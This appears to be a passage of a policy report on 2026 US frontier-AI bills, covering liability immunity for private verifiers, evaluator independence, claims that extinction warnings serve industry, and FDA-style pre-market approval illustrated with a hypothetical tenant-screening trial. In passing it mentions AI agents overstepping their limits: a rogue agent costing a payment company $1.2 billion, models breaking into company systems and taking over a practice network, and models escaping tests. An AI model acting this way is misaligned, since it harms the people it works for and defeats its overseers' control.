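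If an IVO carelessly missed a model's ability to help with a weapon that later killed 60 people, the victims' families could not sue the IVO. A payment company that lost $1.2 billion to a rogue AI agent could not sue the IVO even for deliberate misconduct, because nobody was physically hurt. The families and the company could still sue the developer, because only the IVO is immune.

IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reported that the sponsors' June draft already included a liability shield for IVOs. One reasonable argument for the shield is that a small organization might refuse to assess a model if one mistake could expose it to a billion-dollar claim, and insurers might refuse to cover that risk. But Congress could cap damages instead of nearly abolishing them. The immunity also fits poorly with the case for private assessors made by Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the nonprofit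 that developed the IVO model. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, he calls for competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the July bill, that accountability would come mostly from the threat of losing a license.

These terms could change. Trahan's revised version still relies on IVOs, but the July text is the one that LegiScan lists as introduced.

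### The supply of evaluators and their access to the labs

Few organizations could do an IVO's job today. A Fathom author wrote in the Washington Examiner in June that only a few independent labs were working on the problem and that the science was far from what serious oversight needs. ARI expects the market to take years to develop. The July bill allows for a shortage by giving the largest developers at least a year to hire an IVO after the first one with spare capacity is licensed. The duty to hire one would never begin if no suitable organization applied for a license.

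Demand for AI audits is growing. News From The States reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King sees an advantage in licensing private assessors, because they can change their methods without waiting for Congress to amend a technical standard. That flexibility would be valuable because methods change every few months, but licensing also leaves the government heavily dependent on a handful of assessors.

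Evidence on independence is thin and mixed. Fathom, which hosts a copy of Axios' *Independent AI safety panels*, says on its website that philanthropists fund it and that it accepts no donations from corporations, including frontier labs. But Fathom promotes IVOs, and its funding is not evidence of how future assessors will be funded. According to the Carnegie report, one of its writers has since gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another writer works at Transluce, which evaluates AI models. These ties don't show that the report is biased, but they do show how small the pool of experts is. Rules about an IVO's finances would not stop its staff from hoping for a job at the company they were assessing.

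The July bill would require the largest developers to give IVOs access to whatever unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. Developers could impose only security and confidentiality rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and business information. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Lori Trahan's office quotes, thinks federal third-party evaluation is a very good way to gain insight into the labs and their internal use of models.

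Such access would address part of Data & Society's criticism, because an evaluator who can question a company's staff can learn how its managers respond to a warning, which prompting the model cannot show. It would do less to make evaluators independent, because the developer would still choose the IVO. The SAFE AI draft would instead put government evaluators inside the companies. They would not depend on a developer for their next contract, but they would work for an administration that could have its own reasons to approve or block a model.

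## The charge that existential-risk framing serves the industry

An assessor who needs a developer's business may be lenient with it. Some critics suspect the industry has much more influence than that, and argue that AI companies benefit from the idea that AI could wipe out humanity.

The suspicion took shape in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training more powerful models for six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many academics in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three companies kept building the technology despite the warning. Critics suggested that such warnings could benefit the companies by drawing attention away from present harm, providing free advertising, encouraging rules that keep out competitors,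 giving them a privileged place in policy debates, and reducing their responsibility for what their products do.

### Whether extinction warnings distract people from present harm

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now made this argument in *The Atlantic* in November 2023, just after the British government's AI Safety Summit. They wrote that existential risk plays on people's fears while AI already harms the most vulnerable. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, had put it more bluntly that June at RightsCon, a human-rights conference. She called the extinction narrative a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies, according to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). *Nature*'s editors wrote the same month that "fearmongering narratives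 about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes and disputes that line.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, recruited 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, recruited 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely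 each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The doomsday headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They still considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

The results on distraction are less clear than the paper's title suggests. In May, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with distraction. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses (P = 0.051). The June experiment did not reproduce it. Ratings were an estimated 0.11 points higher, and the reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. June's data are hard to reconcile with a drop as large as May's but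 are compatible with a very small one.

This is good evidence against distraction among the public, but the experiment measured only what survey participants thought after reading five headlines. It doesn't show whether years of such headlines affect Congress's agenda, including what senators put into a bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiment leaves open any effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

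Extinction warnings may not even hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to get people involved in AI governance, report that these warnings have not produced lasting mobilization. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more.

Swoboda and colleagues also examined whether talk of existential risk distracts politicians, and judged the claim largely unsupported. They cited California governor Gavin Newsom's signing of laws against deepfakes and his veto of a bill on catastrophic risk, as well as President Biden's executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. One of the writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer, and later events have weakened their examples. Biden's order is no longer in force, Newsom signed a frontier-safety law in September 2025, and the federal AI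 bills that attracted the most attention in 2026 were about catastrophic risk.

But Congress was failing to pass civil-rights rules for software well before extinction became a topic in Washington. Lawmakers first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have made companies assess their automated decisions for bias, in 2019, and it has never reached a floor vote. In July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that would have banned discriminatory uses of personal data. That bill never reached the floor either, largely because of disputes over preemption and private lawsuits. The reasons the current bills omit discrimination therefore predate the focus on catastrophe, although that focus may make the omission easier to defend.

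### Whether the warnings advertise the product

In AI Now's 2025 report *Artificial Power*, Kate Brennan, Kak and West criticized the mythology around artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most of what people can. They argued that companies use AGI's supposed arrival to make every other concern look small. In 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had called "AI" itself a marketing term that makes automation sound "sophisticated, powerful, or magical". Leach quotes the passage in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026).

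A warning about AI can also work as an advertisement for it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned for years about loss of control, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Leach calculates that this is 222 times the value of the US stock market. Russell wasn't selling anything, but an investor could easily have taken his testimony as a reason to invest in AI.

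It is much harder to show that the warnings bring in money. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. It attracted investors, and the pace of development then made more people worry about extinction.

Claims about a model's dangers can be true even if they also advertise it. When Bender and Gebru first made these arguments, most of the dangers were speculative. Since then, models have broken into real companies' systems, and two of OpenAI's have taken over a hardened practice network. OpenAI may well profit from a reputation for building models that are very good at hacking, but a government still needs to know how good they are. The hype argument applies better to claims that nobody outside a company has checked, which independent testing can address.

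KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reports that Trump called the companies' voluntary safety pact "almost a constitution" for "Super Intelligence", his administration's new name for AI. Venture capitalists and founders in San Francisco were delighted with his hands-off policy. This fits the critics' charge well, since officials described the technology as immensely powerful and then let its makers police themselves. It also fits an argument by Yew and Judge, which Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues summarize in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), that technical claims about safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies.

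### Rules that only the largest companies can meet

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies may seek regulation to keep competitors out. Suppose a safety audit costs $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the audit, while a company with $40 million would spend half. If a law required both to buy the audit, the large company might consider the expense worthwhile because it would burden the smaller competitor far more.

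In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research team, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused large AI companies of using fear to get rules of this kind. Meta had an interest in the matter because strict rules might have stopped it from continuing to release models for anyone to download. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of such accusations when they come from companies that would gain from less regulation.

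AI Now's argument about competition starts from computing power. In 2023, Kak, West and Meredith Whittaker, an AI Now co-founder who now runs the messaging service Signal, wrote that almost every AI startup and lab depended on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computers to train its systems and for access to customers. If they are right, those three companies have less need for laws that keep competitors out, because they already control the computing power competitors need.

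Wei and colleagues asked AI policy experts about capture, which they define as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and advocacy groups, and contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted it. One thought barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most of the experts feared instead that companies would get weak rules or none. Most also thought that US policy was not yet captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. The sample is small and predates all the current bills, but it suggests that the barrier-to-entry theory is more popular in public argument than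 among AI policy experts.

The July FRONTIER Act fits the theory poorly because its duties grow with the size of the company. In the example above, the company with $40 million in revenue would not need an outside auditor. The MONITOR Act fits better because a developer would need approval before releasing one of the most advanced models. A six-month wait would annoy Google but might bankrupt a startup with eight months of cash.

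According to one of the experts, a large company may also want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. Anthropic's support for California's frontier-safety law in 2025 fits this, because the company said that it and other leading labs already followed the practices in the bill. But a company that sincerely believed in its precautions would also want everyone else to adopt them.

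### Companies as the indispensable experts

If the gravest danger comes from the inner workings of a few secret models, lawmakers will turn to the people who built them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this as a route to capture, because policymakers who know they lack expertise ask for it from the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Whittaker thinks the problem begins earlier, with research. Birhane, Angius and colleagues quote her in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* as writing that companies "make the water in which AI research swims", because they control the computers and software that researchers use.

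There is good evidence that companies are listened to more than their critics. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. Reporters also tended to call the company representatives experts and those from civil society skeptics. The experts Wei interviewed named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence, in 15 of 17 interviews, and seven mentioned executives' high status among officials.

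Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She counts ten industry representatives, a figure that seems to include the academics Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she classes as partly industry. Her findings support the claim about access better than the claim about extinction. She found companies promoting, and senators repeating, the ideas that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead. A company can use any of these ideas to make itself indispensable without mentioning extinction.

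Industry doesn't dominate every channel of influence. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited. Among comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil-society organizations cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least in public comments, though companies that can meet officials privately may have less need to cite evidence there.

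Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their own products, usually by playing down the dangers. Money and access probably explain most of the AI companies' influence as well.

Fear of existential risk can also make people less willing to defer to the companies. On 16 September 2026, Public Citizen and 19 other organizations sent Senate leaders a letter on catastrophic risk (posted by ARI, 2026). They called for government rather than the companies to write the safety standards, because the labs "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety".

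### Responsibility for what "the AI" does

Bender said that making software sound like an autonomous thinker is both marketing and "a way to dodge accountability", because it hides the people and companies that build and use it. In March 2023, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the language-model paper answered the call for a pause with a statement that the builders of these systems should be responsible for their products' outputs. The next month, a policy brief led by AI Now urged the European Union not to let developers of general-purpose AI escape responsibility with a legal disclaimer. Applied to extinction, the argument is that a company draws attention away from its current conduct when it warns about what a machine might do in the future.

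The point about language is a good one, because a headline about a model that "escaped" leaves out the engineers who set up the test and the managers who approved it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns that organizations may overstate the independence of AI systems and obscure the human decisions behind them.

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that safety talk can also deflect blame by giving a harmful system a "veneer of safety". For example, a vendor could truthfully advertise that its hiring tool runs on a model with a clean catastrophic-risk assessment, even if the tool was turning away Black applicants.

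Less evidence supports the claim that existential-risk framing has pushed legal liability into the distant future. Florida and eight other states have sued OpenAI since June over harm they say has already happened. The SAFE AI draft would add to developers' liability, and the immunity in the July FRONTIER Act covers IVOs but not developers. The danger is also less distant than it was in 2023, and the signers of the September letter based their warning on that summer's incidents.

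### What companies, trade groups and investors lobby for

The industry spends heavily on influence. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry employed 85% of them. A coalition letter in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) says that AI companies, investors and lobbyists spent hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 to get Congress to block state laws, but it gives no source for that figure.

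To find out what the companies asked for, Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles about AI regulation, 75 of them Reuters reports from around three international AI summits. They recorded 249 instances of tactics such as lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials, along with the arguments that accompanied them. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles. Complaints about red tape came next, at 15%, and appeals to the national interest were also common.

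The counts are rough. Two researchers coded each article separately and at first agreed completely on only 21 of the 100, then settled the rest by discussion. They also chose the other 25 articles from their own collection, and did not try to measure the extent of capture. But the leading arguments are for less regulation, and a company can make all of them without appealing to fear.

Trade groups and investors mostly oppose rules for frontier AI. The Washington Examiner reported that NetChoice objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, have backed a political fund that has promised tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. So much of the industry would not be spending money to stop frontier rules if they benefited the whole industry.

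Some executives have made the same argument as the critics. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as saying that current problems with AI deserve full attention. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticized the focus on existential risk at the 2023 summit.

A few of the leading labs support rules for frontier AI. OpenAI has lobbied for national requirements, and Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation, then later circulated its own draft bill. Such support is weak evidence of what a company wants, let alone why it wants it, because Wei and colleagues report that many companies that endorse regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

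Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported. A company trying to shut out competitors would probably want expensive licenses and slow approvals. The draft looks more like an attempt to keep federal rules light, the outcome most of Wei's experts feared. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill in Congress.

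Who benefits from a rule doesn't settle whether the rule is a good idea. At one of the Senate hearings, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. One of Wei's interviewees similarly described companies trying to move duties from developers to deployers. A law that made employers pay for bias audits might suit a model's developer well, since its customers would be the ones paying. Nobody at the Leadership Conference would accept a benefit to developers as a reason to drop bias audits, and it isn't a good reason to drop weapons tests either.

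### Organizations that sign both kinds of letter

People often described the two camps as rivals in 2023, but by 2026 many of the same organizations were signing each other's letters. The workers' letter posted by the Economic Policy Institute is about discrimination, privacy and surveillance on the job. Its signers include Data & Society and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, as well as the Future of Life Institute, which joined in May after the organizers had sent the letter to Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Demand Progress Action and Public Citizen signed both the Leadership Conference's July letter and the September letter on catastrophic risk.

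| Organization | Workers' letter (by May 2026) | Civil-rights letter (16 July) | Catastrophic-risk letter (16 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Demand Progress Action | No | Signed | Signed |
| Future of Life Institute | Signed | No | Signed |
| Encode AI | Signed | No | Signed |
| Common Cause | No | No | Signed |
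| Leadership Conference | Signed | Signed | No |
| Data & Society | Signed | Signed | No |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Signed | Signed | No |
| AI Now | No | No | No |

Given the table, it is hard to say that civil-rights and accountability groups commonly believe existential-risk framing serves the industry. Public Citizen is a fierce critic of the industry, but it also signed the September letter. The other signers range from the Center for AI Safety's political arm to the Institute for Family Studies, which holds conservative views on marriage and children.

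A missing signature is much weaker evidence of a group's views. The Leadership Conference may not have seen the September letter before it went out, or may not sign anything on AI that omits discrimination. That month it joined Common Cause in another letter that cited models escaping from tests, so it evidently doesn't dismiss loss of control. AI Now signed the June letter that listed cyberattacks and weapons among AI's dangers, though its staff have remained more skeptical of existential-risk framing than the other groups.

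The camps also still ask for different things, and they disagreed even about the audits in the June draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action defended using IVOs as less risky than doing without them. But J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the rules are "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

### Shared remedies and limited time in Congress

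Safety advocates respond to the distraction charge by arguing that the two agendas help each other. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues this and cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiment in support. Swoboda and colleagues similarly suggest that regulating today's harms could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe.

The letters partly support this. In both July and September, the signers asked for mandatory independent audits, government enforcement and freedom for states to go further than Congress. A regulator with the power to demand a developer's records could use it to investigate either kind of harm. But the tests for the two kinds of harm overlap much less than the institutions do, since an expert on viruses can't audit a landlord's screening software.

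Critics answer that Congress can rarely pass two AI laws at once, even if people can worry about more than one problem. In 2026, passing even one was doubtful. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), Gold called the Senate negotiators' bill the most likely vehicle for action that year, but Everett and Gold reported that it had stalled within weeks.

When there is only one bill to carry them, concerns about AI that reinforce each other in public debate can compete in the Senate. Suppose a bill on catastrophic risk has 62 supporters and needs 60 to overcome a filibuster. If adding mandatory bias audits gains two votes and loses five, the bill has 59, and its sponsors must choose between a narrow law and no law. But adding civil-rights protections could also gain more votes than it lost, which would favor the broader bill. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat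 on the Commerce Committee, is trying to keep the subjects together. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks and other AI harms".

Signing a letter requires little sacrifice from an organization, so the alliance has not yet faced a hard test. Americans for Responsible Innovation would face one if it had to decide whether to keep asking for bias audits in a safety bill that might fail because of them.

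## Drug-style approval before an AI product is sold

If Congress writes a law against the harms the civil-rights groups describe, it will have to decide who must produce the evidence, and when. At present, a rejected applicant or an enforcement agency usually has to show afterwards that a system caused harm. Under pre-market approval, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved the sale. The best-known American example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell.

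### How the FDA approves a drug

A drug company needs the FDA's agreement twice, first to test a drug on people and then to sell it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) sets out the main steps:

1. After laboratory and animal tests, the company asks to begin human trials. It submits the animal results, the study design and the lead investigator's qualifications, and an ethics board must approve the study. The trial can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
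2. The company runs trials in phases. The first usually gives the drug to fewer than 100 people to find a safe dose. The second tests it on up to several hundred patients, and the third on hundreds or thousands, often against a placebo or an existing treatment.
3. The company applies to sell the drug for a stated use, such as treating high blood pressure in adults. The application includes the trial results, the manufacturing process and a proposed label.
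4. FDA staff assess whether the drug is safe and effective for that use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and whether the label is appropriate.
5. The FDA approves the drug or refuses. It can attach conditions, such as further trials or limits on distribution, and the company can appeal.
6. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days. The FDA can order more studies, ask for a recall or withdraw its approval.

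Before a trial starts, the company and FDA staff agree on an end point, the outcome that will show whether the drug works. If that outcome would take years to observe, they may use a surrogate end point, such as a shrinking tumor instead of longer survival. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

The AI Now Institute recounts that Congress added these powers over decades, mostly after scandals. A 1906 law dealt mainly with labels. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to prove a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 it also required proof that the drug worked, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in countries that had approved it.

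The FDA's power comes mainly from deciding whether a drug can be sold. A large technology company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but a drug company can't sell its drug without approval. It therefore pays for the trials itself, and the regulator doesn't have to find injured patients to learn that a drug is dangerous. Doctors and insurers provide a second check, because they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that the FDA has approved.

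The FDA has less leverage after approval. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

### What AI Now took from the FDA

In late 2023, the AI Now Institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss whether the United States needed an "FDA for AI". The institute's memo on the meeting lists Meredith Whittaker, Deborah Raji and staff from EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology among the participants. According to the memo, the participants did not always agree, so the memo is not evidence of what those organizations want.

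According to the report AI Now published the following August, many participants answered, "No, at least not in that exact form." The report takes no position on whether to create a new agency and calls the FDA comparison a blunt metaphor. It is more useful as an account of which parts of drug regulation could work for AI, and where.

AI Now considers approval before sale potentially the most powerful stage of regulation, because that is when a company has the strongest reason to cooperate. It contrasts this with red-teaming, in which companies usually choose the tests and look only for failures. A red team might find that a hiring tool leaks personal data without testing whether it picks better employees.

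Requiring approval also produces information about products. AI Now draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out. Drug companies must report trial data to a public database, and the FDA publishes its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. A similar rule for AI could be valuable even if the regulator rarely refused a product, because researchers and injured people would have records to examine.

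AI Now's most distinctive argument in the report is that policymakers have concentrated on AI's harms while taking its benefits for granted. If a product does nothing useful, even a small risk is too much. Requiring proof of benefit could keep some products off the market, because their makers have no accepted way to show that they work. The FRONTIER Act also weighs benefits against risks, but it counts "anticipated" benefits and does not require a trial to confirm them.

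AI Now thinks these controls suit finished products better than general models, because a regulator can test a product for its intended use. For the underlying model, it would at least require developers to document the model and its training data. A note in the report suggests a way to do this without publishing trade secrets. The supplier of a drug ingredient can give the FDA a confidential file, which the agency consults when a drug company applies to use that ingredient. A model developer could file its training records the same way, and every company that built a product on the model could cite them.

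AI Now and EPIC made an earlier, bolder proposal with Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The three groups published it as Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) on 10 August 2023, the day before a hacker convention was due to host a huge public red-teaming event, according to a release from Accountable Tech (2023). They wanted companies to prove at every stage that their systems were not harmful, whether these were large models or automated decision systems. They cited drug approval as a guide but said they were "not necessarily" calling for a new agency.

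The framework would ban some uses outright, including predictive policing and fully automated hiring. Other systems would need evidence before launch and yearly civil-rights and privacy assessments afterwards, with independent auditors. The groups distrusted any oversight that relied mainly on auditors under contract to the company. That objection would apply to the private assessors in the FRONTIER Act, though the framework predates the bill by almost three years.

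The framework acknowledges that a job-screening system and a large language model need very different tests, but doesn't say what evidence would be enough for the language model. The 2024 report discusses this difficulty more openly. Khlaaf and West argued in 2025 that engineers can judge safety only for a particular use, which supports the focus on finished products. AI Now does not appear to have published a fuller approval scheme since the 2024 report. West's Senate testimony in June 2026 was about the industry's risks to the economy, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

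### A tenant-screening system

None of these documents describes a product going through the whole process, but a hypothetical example can show what approval would involve. A company wants to sell landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will fall two months behind on rent within a year. The score's stated use is to help private landlords choose among applicants who meet their income requirements. The company claims that the score will reduce unpaid rent without leading landlords to turn away more good tenants.

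The equivalent of animal testing would be to test the system on old tenancy records that were not used to train it. This costs little, but landlords have payment records only for people they accepted, so the test can't show whether a rejected applicant would have paid.

For the main trial, the company could randomly assign 100 buildings to use the score and 100 to keep their current methods. To learn about mistaken rejections, the landlords in each group would also accept a total of 500 randomly chosen applicants whom they would otherwise have rejected. The company would cover any unpaid rent. If 240 of these 1,000 applicants fell behind by $3,000 each, that would cost $720,000, plus any eviction expenses.

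These could be the results, scaled to 10,000 applicants:

| Outcome | Current methods | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants rejected | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Accepted tenants who fell behind | 640 (8%) | 400 (5%) |
| Rejected applicants who would have paid | 1,640 | 1,400 |
| Black applicants among those wrongly rejected | 400 | 500 |

The score works as the company claims. Fewer tenants fall behind on rent, and landlords wrongly reject 240 fewer people overall. But they wrongly reject 100 more Black applicants, an increase that doesn't show up in the average. A regulator that checked only the agreed end point would approve the product, so the trial would need to include results by group from the start. About 1,050 tenants in each half of the trial would usually be enough to detect a fall in arrears from 8% to 5%, if similarities between tenants in the same building are ignored, but comparing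 racial groups would take many more.

The regulator could refuse approval or require the company to fix the tenant-screening score first. It would have to adapt the FDA's weighing of benefits and risks, because a patient who takes a drug usually gets both. With the score, the landlord gets much of the benefit, while a rejected applicant bears the harm and may never have agreed to be scored. AI Now stresses this difference between the people who use AI and the people they use it on. A trial would therefore need safeguards for applicants in addition to the landlords' consent.

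If the company fixed the problem, the label would list the approved use, the error rates for each group and the kinds of applicants missing from the trial. If the trial had included nobody with a housing voucher, the label would include a warning to landlords not to use the score on voucher holders. A lawsuit has already led to a narrower version of this rule. In 2024, the screening company SafeRent settled claims on behalf of Black and Hispanic renters with vouchers, without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to outside validation before using a new score on such renters.

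After approval, the company would report results for each group every year and serious errors, such as confusing two people with the same name, within 15 days. Landlords would have to keep accepting a small random sample of low-scoring applicants so that the company could still find out how often low scores are wrong. The regulator could specify in advance that it would withdraw approval for a sharp rise in wrongful rejections for any group, hiding results, or selling the score for an unapproved purpose such as hiring. A company that runs the score on its own servers could switch it off in a day, whereas a drug recall has to reach pharmacies and patients, but applicants who had already been wrongly rejected would not get the apartments they lost.

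### A general-purpose chatbot

The same process fails at the first step for a general-purpose chatbot. Its developer can say that it answers questions and helps with tasks, but a trial can't test a use that broad. Some people will ask it to correct an essay, and others will ask whether chest pain is an emergency. AI Now Institute similarly concludes that evaluators can't easily judge the safety and efficacy of a general-purpose system when they don't know its full range of uses.

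Without a stated use, the developer and the regulator can't agree on an end point. They could choose a test score, but it wouldn't be a surrogate for any particular outcome. They also couldn't choose the right participants for the trial or decide what to compare the chatbot with. The alternative to a chatbot that corrects essays is a teacher, while the alternative to one that gives medical advice at midnight may be no advice at all. Results for different groups also depend on the use, since a model can treat groups equally in one task and unequally in another.

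The developer could instead seek approval for one use, such as teaching algebra, and label everything else as untested. Roughly a fifth of American prescriptions are for unapproved uses, but the doctors who write them are trained to judge whether the use is sensible and have a duty to the patient. Most chatbot users have no such intermediary, and if an algebra tutor could discuss any subject, nearly everything they did with it would be outside its approved use. The label would also resemble the legal disclaimers that AI Now asked the European Union to reject.

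A regulator could still apply some steps of drug approval to a chatbot, such as demanding training records, testing for known hazards, collecting incident reports and ordering the developer to take the chatbot offline. For the rest, AI Now suggests looking to financial regulation, because financial regulators worry about failures that spread through a whole system. They ask how a bank would survive a hypothetical crisis. An AI regulator could ask what would happen if triage tools at 40 hospitals ran on the same model and all began making the same mistake on the same day.

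### The same gate with a different question

The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, but for the most advanced models rather than finished products. Its regulator would check only whether a model was too dangerous to release, while the FDA also checks whether a product does what its maker claims. A harmless but useless model could therefore get a license, although the FDA would refuse such a drug.

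The tenant-screening score could run on a licensed model without anyone measuring how often it wrongly rejects applicants. A model could also perform very well in a cancer-diagnosis trial and still be able to help someone make a pathogen, which the trial would not test for. Drug-style approval of products would therefore not replace capability evaluations of the underlying models.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would also set a condition for release, but its computing threshold would exclude a small screening program. The Energy Department's testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

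The Trump administration briefly used the FDA comparison too. In May 2026, the economic adviser Kevin Hassett said new models should reach the public only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker, encouraging but not requiring developers to give the government early access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The classified tests behind the order concern cyber capabilities, and the order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

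Later that month, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". The government has published neither its standard nor its evidence, so even if this is licensing, it lacks the parts of the FDA's procedure that AI Now values most. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* similarly argues that a secret examination by an intelligence agency does not amount to passing a safety review.

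A mandatory system would probably need an act of Congress. In May, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, discussed with Lawfare why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require approval. AI Now advises Congress to write that authority into law explicitly, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

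### Delay and lost benefits

The oldest objection to the FDA is that patients can die while they wait for a good drug. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists have suggested that the number also fell because researchers were running out of easy discoveries. Delay still harms some patients, and the harm is hard to see because they don't know that an earlier approval would have helped them.

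The same is true of the tenant-screening score. If landlords would use it on 500,000 applicants a year, a one-year trial would mean a net 12,000 wrongful rejections that the score could have prevented. Selling it without a trial would mean 5,000 more wrongful rejections of Black applicants each year until someone noticed. If that took four years, the total would reach 20,000, which is more than 12,000, so a trial that led the company to fix the bias would seem worthwhile. If an audit found the problem within a year, the delay would do more harm than the bias by this count. Civil-rights law does not let a landlord offset harm to Black applicants against gains for others, so the count can't determine whether the score is lawful. It does show that the case for approval is weaker where audits after launch are quick and reliable.

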